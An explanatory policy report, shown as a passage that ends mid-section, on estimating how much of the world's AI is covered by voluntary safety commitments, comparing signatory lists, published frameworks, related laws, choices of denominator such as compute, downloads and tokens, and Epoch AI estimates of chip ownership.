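# Measuring how much of the world's AI falls under voluntary safety commitments

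## Voluntary safety regimes and who has signed them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make without being legally required to. A company typically promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, put safeguards in place before release, and tell outsiders something about the results. Since May 2024, governments and industry bodies have collected such promises on at least five lists. The lists only partly overlap, and some well-known developers appear on none of them.

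The share of the world's AI that voluntary safety commitments would cover, if every signatory kept its word, depends first on who has signed, because that determines whose models count. It also depends on what is measured, such as computing power, model downloads or everyday use.

### Developers, hosts and users

A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images or code until the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, produce useful output. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. A host keeps the model on its computers and sells access to it, or offers the files for download. One company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft develops models and also rents out other companies' models through its cloud, while Hugging Face mainly hosts files that other people upload.

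Safety commitments apply mostly to developers, and how much control a developer has over a model after release depends on how it releases the model. With a closed model, the parameters stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the parameters. A promise to test before release makes sense for both kinds of model, but a promise to shut a model down affects only the copies that the developer runs. A separate difficulty is whether any promise applies to a version that someone else has modified.

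To turn signatures into a share, one first picks a commitment list. Every company on it counts as a committed developer. Nominal coverage is then:

nominal coverage = (amount belonging to developers on the list) ÷ (amount belonging to all developers)

The amount of AI might be measured in chips, downloads or tokens (the small pieces of text that companies use to count a model's input and output). Nominal coverage counts every signature in full, while adjusted coverage is lower because it discounts weak or broken promises.

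### What the signatories promised

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen original signatories: nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu. Four more joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025): Nvidia and the start-up Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. The British government added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,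 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

At Seoul, companies mainly promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on assessing and limiting severe risks, before the next summit in France in February 2025. In it, each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to conduct internal and external red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour), protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on how they carried out these commitments, except for sensitive commercial information.

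The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, they exclude a small model from Google or Meta however many people use it, and they may not cover any model from a signatory whose best model is well behind the leaders. Nominal coverage counts everything a signatory makes, so it is closer to an upper bound on how much AI the Seoul text covers than to an estimate.

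Seven months later a Chinese industry body, the AI Industry Alliance, launched its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, with seventeen initial signatories. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists them by their registered names in English translation, so some are hard to recognize. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI, and "Beijing Volcano Engine" is the cloud arm of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Someone who searched the list for "DeepSeek" would find nothing and might wrongly record the company as uncommitted. The other signatories were Alibaba, Baidu, Megvii, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant, 360, SenseTime, Tencent, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and China Mobile.

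These companies made six commitments: to set up safety teams and manage risk across a model's life, to test models before each release or update, to protect data, to secure the infrastructure, to be open about capabilities and limits, and to carry out safety research. The Chinese text overlaps with the Seoul text on red-teaming and disclosure. Unlike the Seoul text, it also commits signatories to adopt appropriate safety measures for "open-source initiatives". It commits companies to ordinary safety practice, but to much less on catastrophic risk. Its nearest equivalent to a Seoul threshold is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", and it does not require companies to publish a framework, stop developing a model or hold one back.

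Companies choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, but the Code is a way to show compliance with duties that the EU AI Act imposes whether or not they sign. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. One measure commits signatories to defining measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and tracks company policies). By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer signed.

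Two further lists date from the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord can look like two agreements because it has two titles. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon had people at the lunch where the chief executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed it.

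Under the accord, each company is to put internal controls on its models, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the internal and external auditors' reports. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". The September text had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists some that the companies have since agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. Nobody can yet say whether the signatories have observed the accord, because the first deadline has not passed.

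The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten company signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also lists six governments and notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but omits Sakana AI. It is unclear whether the company withdrew or was left out by mistake, but the difference hardly affects any estimate of the share of world AI covered. The absence of Google, Meta, the United States and China, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms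 sign Macron’s Paris Call*, matters more.

The Paris text uses stronger wording for some measures than for others. Developers "commit" to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They only "acknowledge" the danger of someone stripping the safeguards out of a model. They "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management and of protection for internal researchers, and are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure. The text sets no common risk limits.

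### The lists side by side

The table shows where the larger developers stand on all five lists. The EU column gives each company's status in August 2025, and the Chinese column covers the first seventeen signatories. The last column shows whether the company had published a safety framework by December 2025.

| Developer | Seoul | Chinese alliance | EU Code | White House accord | Paris Call | Framework published |
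|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | No | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
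| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 01.AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Tencent | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Baidu | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Huawei | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
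| ByteDance | No | Through Volcano Engine | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Xiaomi | No | No | No | No | No | No |

All six signatories of the White House accord had already signed at Seoul, so the accord adds promises but no companies. The Paris Call adds five companies to the Seoul twenty, most of them small or specialised. Black Forest Labs, for example, makes image models, and Synthesia makes video avatars. Hugging Face, also among the five, is a leading host of open-weight models, but its signature does not extend to the developers whose files it distributes. Alibaba's models, for instance, do not come under the Paris Call just because people can download them from Hugging Face.

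Coverage figures depend mainly on whether they use the Seoul list, the Chinese list or both. The two lists share three companies and together hold thirty-four. Suppose that in a hypothetical market, of every 100 tokens, 50 come from models by Google, OpenAI and other Western signatories of the Seoul commitments, 5 from Zhipu and MiniMax, 35 from Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, and 10 from Moonshot and Xiaomi. Coverage is then 55% on the Seoul list, 40% on the Chinese list and 90% on the two combined. A coverage figure is close to meaningless without the name of its list, and the combined figure counts companies that promised to halt dangerous development together with companies whose commitments have no such clause.

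### Chinese developers

A developer's nationality is a poor guide to whether it has made a safety commitment. Nine of the eleven Chinese developers in the table are on at least one list. Zhipu was among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. All three made the same promise on thresholds and halting as OpenAI and Google.

Volcano Engine, the ByteDance subsidiary that sells the group's Doubao models to businesses, signed the Chinese commitments, but ByteDance itself did not. It is sensible to count all the group's models as committed on the Chinese list, since the same models serve both the cloud customers and the consumer app. A stricter reading would cover only what Volcano Engine itself sells. The choice affects only the Chinese and combined lists, because ByteDance has signed nothing at Seoul, Washington or Paris.

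Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, and Xiaomi are absent from all five. The alliance described its seventeen as the first companies to sign, so others may have signed later. A Moonshot or Xiaomi signature after December 2024 would raise coverage on the Chinese list but would not change the Seoul figure. Until such a signature is found, both companies count as uncommitted. Their models are a useful test of any estimate because a method that counts them as covered must contain an error.

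### From a signature to a published framework

Signing takes little effort, and the Seoul commitments had only one deliverable that outsiders could check, a published framework due in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, separates three stages when it tracks the eight companies it grades: signing, publishing a framework, and putting the framework into practice. Practice is much harder for outsiders to verify than publication, and some of the institute's highest marks for it rest on the companies' own survey answers.

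Ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a framework, or 60% of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The 60% figure counts OpenAI and Magic equally, so it is a poor measure of the share of AI covered.

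All three Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments are among the six signatories that had not published a safety framework as of December 2025. Mistral's case is different because it also signed the EU Code, which separately expects a written safety framework for the company's most capable models. Mistral could in principle have such a framework without publishing it in full.

Some published frameworks lack contents the Seoul text called for. METR compared the twelve documents and found that nine contained capability thresholds (all but those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia), nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Combining METR's lists shows that only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They were the only ones of the twenty signatories whose frameworks matched the Seoul promise on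 its most demanding point. A strict commitment list could start with these six, but METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

Since December 2025, companies have mostly revised existing frameworks. METR's index shows that Anthropic moved to version 3.0 in February 2026 and to 3.4 later in the year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by July. All five already had one. A separate assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also covers twelve developers. None of these sources shows a thirteenth company publishing a framework, so twelve remains the figure to use. That figure is a year old, though, and anyone whose result depends on Mistral or Zhipu should check those companies' sites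 first.

### Where law has taken over

The Future of Life Institute tied the 2026 revisions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Some companies are now legally required to do part of what they promised in 2024, which complicates any count of voluntary commitments.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest case of a voluntary commitment becoming law. It requires companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, in the wording METR quotes. The biggest American developers therefore have a legal duty to publish the kind of framework that was the main promise made at Seoul. They must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law lets them choose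 the thresholds. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law holds it to its current policy, which may be weaker than the one it published to honour the Seoul promise.

New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 2027, also for developers with revenue above $500 million. These developers will have to report to the state within 72 hours of a serious safety incident. There is no federal counterpart. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap in place of legislation that Trump opposes, although the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

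The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice but still has these duties and must show compliance another way. A "No" in the EU column therefore matters less than a "No" under Seoul, whose commitments are not backed by law.

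Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Moonshot and Xiaomi, which are on no voluntary list, are still subject to these rules. But the rules mainly cover content, personal data and labelling, and have no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds for severe risk. They also apply only to services for the Chinese public, so they don't cover a copy of a Moonshot model that somebody downloads and runs in Germany.

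The simplest way to measure nominal coverage is to count only developers that have signed. A signatory still counts if the law now requires what it promised, but legal duties alone don't qualify a developer. If they did, coverage on the Seoul list would have jumped in January 2026 without any new signatures, and Moonshot would become a "committed developer" because of a registration rule in Beijing.

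Measuring what the voluntary regimes add requires excluding, for each developer, every promise that the law already enforces. For OpenAI or Google, this excludes publishing a framework but leaves the commitment to halt development when mitigations fail. For signatories of the White House accord, it also leaves the commitments to an external auditor and a board committee. Magic, a smaller signatory, falls below California's revenue threshold, so its commitment to publish still counts as voluntary. The law also affects how to interpret METR's count. In December 2025 California's duty had not yet begun, so the twelve frameworks were still largely evidence that companies were keeping their promises. A framework that a large American developer publishes or maintains in 2026 is weaker evidence of this, because the company would now be breaking the law without one.

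## Choosing what to divide by

The denominator, the total of which coverage is a share, can change the answer as much as the choice of commitment list does.

### The formula and a worked example

Give each developer i an amount w_i, such as its number of chips or the tokens its models process. Give it also a value c_i, which is 1 if the developer is on the list and 0 if it is not. Then:

nominal coverage = Σ(w_i × c_i) ÷ Σ w_i

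The Σ sign means a sum over all developers. Adjusted coverage uses the same formula with values of c_i between 0 and 1.

A hypothetical market has three developers. A sells access to closed models, while B and C publish open-weight models. A and C have signed the commitments, but B has not.

| Quantity | A (closed, committed) | B (open, uncommitted) | C (open, committed) | Nominal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
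| Compute | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Downloads | 0% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Tokens | 40% | 45% | 15% | 55% |
| Revenue | 80% | 8% | 12% | 92% |

Coverage ranges from 25% to 92% for the same companies and signatures, depending on what we divide by. Averaging the four figures would not help, because downloads and dollars have no common unit. Download coverage also leaves out A, which publishes no weights, so A's signature has no effect on that figure.

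The formula also shows how much each new signature would add to coverage. If B signed, coverage would rise by B's share, which is 8 points if measured by revenue but 75 points if measured by downloads. An official deciding whether to try to persuade B could reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

Real data rarely include every developer. If unmeasured developers account for a fraction u of the total, true coverage lies between (1 − u) × measured coverage, if none of them has signed, and that figure plus u, if all of them have. With measured coverage of 55% and a fifth of all tokens unmeasured, the range is 44% to 64%. Quoting only the 55% assumes that unmeasured developers signed at the same rate as measured ones. True coverage is probably lower, since most small developers are not on any list of signatories.

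### Which risk each quantity tracks

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advise regulators to start with the risk they want to counter, then ask which models could pose it, and only then look for a metric that identifies those models. The same order works for measuring coverage. Three risks matter most here: that somebody develops a dangerous capability, that a dangerous model spreads too widely to be recalled, and that everyday use leads to misuse and error.

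| Denominator | Risk it tracks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Development of dangerous capability, loosely | Includes chips that only serve users |
| Training compute | Development of dangerous capability | Misses gains from better algorithms |
| Capability | Development of dangerous capability, most directly | Test scores do not add up to a total |
| Downloads | Spread beyond recall | Downloads are not copies in use |
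| Tokens | Everyday misuse and error | One long automated task can outweigh many conversations |
| Users | Everyday misuse and error | Light and heavy users count the same |
| Revenue | Everyday use by paying customers | Free use counts for nothing |

Chips are an ambiguous measure because a company can use them to build its next model or to run its current ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they divide their computing between research, customers and internal use, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. In their invented examples, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute for research on new capabilities, and one that is slowing down uses 20%. One company could therefore do more than three times as much of this research as another with the same number of chips.

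Training compute leaves out the chips that serve users, but it relates to risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text), which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses almost the same phrase. Both papers still favour it as a first filter because it is easy to measure. When Heim and Koessler compared eleven possible metrics, they rated training compute medium for correlation with risk and high for ease of measurement. They rated capability tests slightly higher for correlation with risk but lower for ease of measurement.

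The proxy looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A denominator that counts only training runs above 10^26 would leave out those models, some of which are among the most capable in the world. Because Anthropic has signed the Seoul list, the omission would also make that list's coverage look too low.

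Measuring capability directly avoids this problem, but capability scores can't be added into a total from which to take a share. A model that scores 60 on a test is not twice as capable as one that scores 30, and ten weak models do not add up to a strong one. Pretraining loss has the same defect, and it also misses part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it reflects how well a raw model compresses text and does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code or solve science problems. A workable substitute is to choose a threshold score and calculate what share of the models above it come from committed developers.

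Downloads track a model's spread because a developer cannot withdraw copies that others hold. The first few copies matter most for recall, though, and later downloads are an imprecise measure of how widely the model has spread. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open language models, counts every request for a model file as a download. A test script that fetches a file every night would therefore add 365 downloads a year, and a company that fetched it once and served a million customers would add one.

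Tokens and users are better guides to everyday harm. Heim and Koessler expect the number of users to track accidents and, to some extent, misuse. They do not expect it to track misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, or harm before release, such as the theft of a model's weights. High coverage of users therefore reveals little about what happens inside laboratories. Revenue is a poorer guide to use, because B's models can be widely used and earn almost nothing. It is more useful as an early sign of who will be able to pay for the next generation of chips.

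### Stock, date, region and scope

A stock is everything that has built up so far, and a flow is what is added or used in a given period. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million of the 2.04 billion cumulative downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, or 46%. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads against 71.2 million for the next eight major developers together, or 68% of the total for all nine. The two percentages don't cover identical groups of developers, but Qwen's share is clearly higher in the monthly figures. Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones, so measuring flow instead of stock would raise coverage on the Chinese list and lower it on the Seoul list.

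A stock, or cumulative total, is better for measuring how widely models have spread, because old copies still work. To measure what people use now, a flow, or total for a given period, is better, although one busy month can distort it. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that February, and Qwen's share in the same comparison for December 2025 is 59%.

A company's share of the world's AI chips depends on whether the total includes all chips sold or only those in operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million may have been running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million would be 8.5% of the chips sold and up to 14% of those in operation.

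Dates matter because shares can change faster than anyone updates the figures. Chinese developers' share of open-model tokens on the API router OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in fourteen months. The list of signatories also changes, and Nvidia and MiniMax count as Seoul signatories only from February 2025. Coverage can therefore rise from one year to the next because new companies signed or because existing signatories grew. Recalculating both years with the same list separates the two effects.

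"Region" can mean where a developer has its headquarters, where the chips are or where the users live. Lambert and Brand assign models by headquarters, which suits a comparison of national industries. A German ministry that wanted to know how much of the AI its citizens use comes from committed developers would instead need usage data from Germany. A world average could be badly wrong for Germany if Germans preferred different models from the rest of the world.

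The easiest choice to overlook is which systems to count as AI. Much of what people call AI computing goes to systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements, and Epoch AI cites estimates that these took about half of Meta's in mid-2025. Lambert and Brand count only language models and leave out image generators. Suppose that 30 of A's 70 points of compute in the invented market run a recommender system. Taking those 30 points out of both the top and the bottom of the formula lowers coverage from 90% to 86%, or 60 ÷ 70. Taking them out of the top alone gives 60%, which is the share of all AI computing that goes to committed developers' language models. Both measures are reasonable, but people who treat them as the same will disagree for no good reason.

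### Who gets the credit for use

The share of tokens covered by safety commitments depends on whether each request counts toward the model's maker, its host or the owner of the chips, which may be three different companies.

Suppose that in the invented market, A also runs a cloud service, which handles 20 of B's 45 points of token share. Each maker serves all other use of its models itself. A rents its computers from D, a company that has signed no safety commitments, while B and C own theirs.

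- Credit to the maker gives 55%, as before.
- Credit to the host moves 20 points from B to A and gives 75%.
- Credit to the chip owner moves everything that A runs to D, leaves only C's 15 points as committed and gives 15%.

The maker should get the credit in most cases, because the commitments are mainly promises about how developers test and release models. Crediting the host makes sense for a narrower question, such as who could spot a fraudster's account and close it. The 75% figure is meaningful only if the commitment's text covers hosting. Crediting chip owners would suit a study of physical control, since they can cut off power or access, but they usually know little about what a model is doing.

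Epoch AI had the same problem when it estimated OpenAI's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives some of the revenue but does not control the computers. Including the compute Microsoft uses for this would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and perhaps as much as 50%. Whether this compute is assigned to Microsoft or OpenAI makes no difference for the Seoul list, because both companies have signed, as long as the same chips are not counted twice.

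Crediting a data centre to its user instead of its owner can change coverage on one list but not on another. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments, so coverage on that list is the same either way. Of the two, only Anthropic signed the Paris Call, so the data centre counts as covered on that list only if it is credited to its user.

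### When one developer is enough

Suppose committed developers account for 95% of the world's AI, and an uncommitted developer with the other 5% releases a model that helps somebody start a pandemic. People would fall ill whichever company's models they used, so the commitments would not have protected them, even though the 95% figure was correct.

Economists describe this problem in terms of public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who did not help provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good may equal the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot), rather than the sum of all contributions. The usual example of a weakest link is a low island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the island floods even if 95% of the wall is sound.

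*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI safety has parts of each kind. Agreeing on common standards for safety tests takes the combined effort of many organisations. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system is safe would be a best shot, because one team could make it and everyone could use it. Basic safety practice is a weakest link, since unsafe development in one country could endanger all the others, as a disease outbreak can. An earlier classification by the research group AI Impacts (2016) included a fourth category, mutual restraint, in which countries provide the good by not doing something. Its example is nuclear non-proliferation. The Seoul promise to halt dangerous development also belongs in this category, and it fails as soon as one capable developer carries on.

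Deliberate misuse fits the weakest-link pattern well, because attackers choose their tools. If A's model refuses to help with a cyberattack and B's is just as capable, the attacker will use B's, and it hardly matters whether B has 45% of the market or 5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly says that one company's strong security does little if its competitors release vulnerable systems. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) adds that competition may also weaken safety at the companies that have made commitments. It reads OpenAI's framework as treating competitive pressure as a possible reason to tolerate more danger. If so, an uncommitted rival with 5% of the market also affects safety in the committed 95%.

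Accidents are different because they involve chance. Imagine twenty developers able to build a catastrophic system, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Suppose nineteen of them sign commitments that cut their risk to 0.1% each, and the last does nothing. The total falls to about 7%. The holdout accounts for most of what remains, but the commitments have still removed most of the risk. The result depends on how reckless the holdout is. If its risk were 60%, the total would be about 61% even with the other nineteen commitments in place. Coverage is 95% of developers in both cases, so that figure alone can't distinguish them.

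A second reply to the weakest-link objection is that perhaps very few developers could build such a system at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that frontier training is so expensive, and so easy to detect, that international governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and fifty-nine manufacturers each. If every company able to train a dangerous model had signed, the many small developers without commitments would matter much less, and the main figure to track would be the share of frontier training compute that commitments cover. Heim and Koessler support part of this argument, pointing out that a developer cannot simply use less compute to escape a threshold, because its model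 would generally be less capable.

The argument is stronger about who reaches a dangerous capability first than about who reaches it eventually. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million in 2024, and for a run of 10^25, $7 million. Many more organisations can afford the smaller run, and both costs fall as chips improve. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, as IT之家 also reported, that regulators of large developers set their threshold at 10^25, because 10^26 could miss capable models. The cost of training also doesn't protect against an attacker who downloads or steals a finished model.

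The last holdout may also have its own reasons to take care. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports laboratory experiments in which people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. That makes sense, because under the weakest-link rule nobody can make up for a gap in the sea wall by building their own stretch higher. But a company may not see its position this way. It may doubt that the danger is real, and it pays for its own precautions while the benefits go to everyone.

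For harms that grow with use, the share is directly informative. Wrong medical answers and petty frauds add up across millions of conversations, and one careless developer cannot undo the reduction in harm achieved by the rest. If committed developers' models caused half as many such harms per token as other models, the 55% token coverage in the invented market would mean 27.5% less harm than if nobody had signed. Each further point of coverage would remove another 0.5% of the original total. The halving is an assumption, and the reduction would be smaller if fraudsters moved to B.

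For catastrophic risks, a coverage figure should come with a measure of how far the best model from an uncommitted developer is behind the best model in the world. At 95% coverage, a gap of several years leaves time to prepare, but if there is no gap, the other 5% could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

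## Estimates of who owns and who uses AI chips

Chips are a convenient starting point for measuring coverage because a few companies make nearly all of them and most of those companies report their sales to investors. The fullest public figures come from Epoch AI, which separately estimates who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. The two sets of estimates differ greatly. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any chips and rent almost everything they use from cloud companies. Google owns about a quarter of the world total, but much of it serves Google's cloud customers or parts of Google that have little to do with its AI lab.

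Developers on the Seoul list owned about 69% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The five largest AI labs, which all belong to companies on that list, used about 38% of the chips then running.

### From chip sales to owners

Epoch starts with chip makers' accounts, dividing the revenue from each chip by its average price to estimate how many were sold. Some chips are much faster than others, so Epoch converts them all to H100-equivalents. It takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7, one of Google's own chips, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

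The conversion to H100-equivalents uses each chip's theoretical peak speed. Memory and software also affect how useful a chip is, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. It can be misleading for inference. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A company with mostly new chips can therefore serve more users than a company with the same number of H100-equivalents in older chips.

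Next, Epoch assigns the chips to owners. It credits Google with all of its TPUs up to the end of 2025, Amazon with all of its Trainium chips, and Chinese companies collectively with all of Huawei's chips. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and often sells to them through server makers. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the biggest cloud and internet companies, usually about half. Epoch divides that share among them using analysts' estimates. These put Microsoft, for example, at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres brought in about 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was a little over 21%.

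Epoch then compares the results with what the buyers say they spend on buildings and equipment. The analysts' figures gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI work quickly. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

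A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the biggest customers pay less for each one. If they account for a fraction h of sales and get a discount d, they receive more chips per dollar than the average price implies, by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch multiplies their chip counts by it.

Epoch counts the chips in xAI's data centres. For CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, it starts from chip counts in a stock-market filing. Epoch runs the whole calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. The headline figure is the median result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

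### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

By the last quarter of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The company figures in the table below come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch's data in April. The percentages are based on a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

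| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold | On the Seoul list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | Yes |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | Yes |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 13% | Yes |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 11% | Yes |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% | No |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% | No |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% | Yes |
| Chinese companies, legal supply | Just over 1 million | Just over 5% | Three developers only |
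| Chinese companies, smuggled chips | 660,000 | 3% | Three developers only |
| Everyone else | About 2.5 million | 13% | Mostly unknown |

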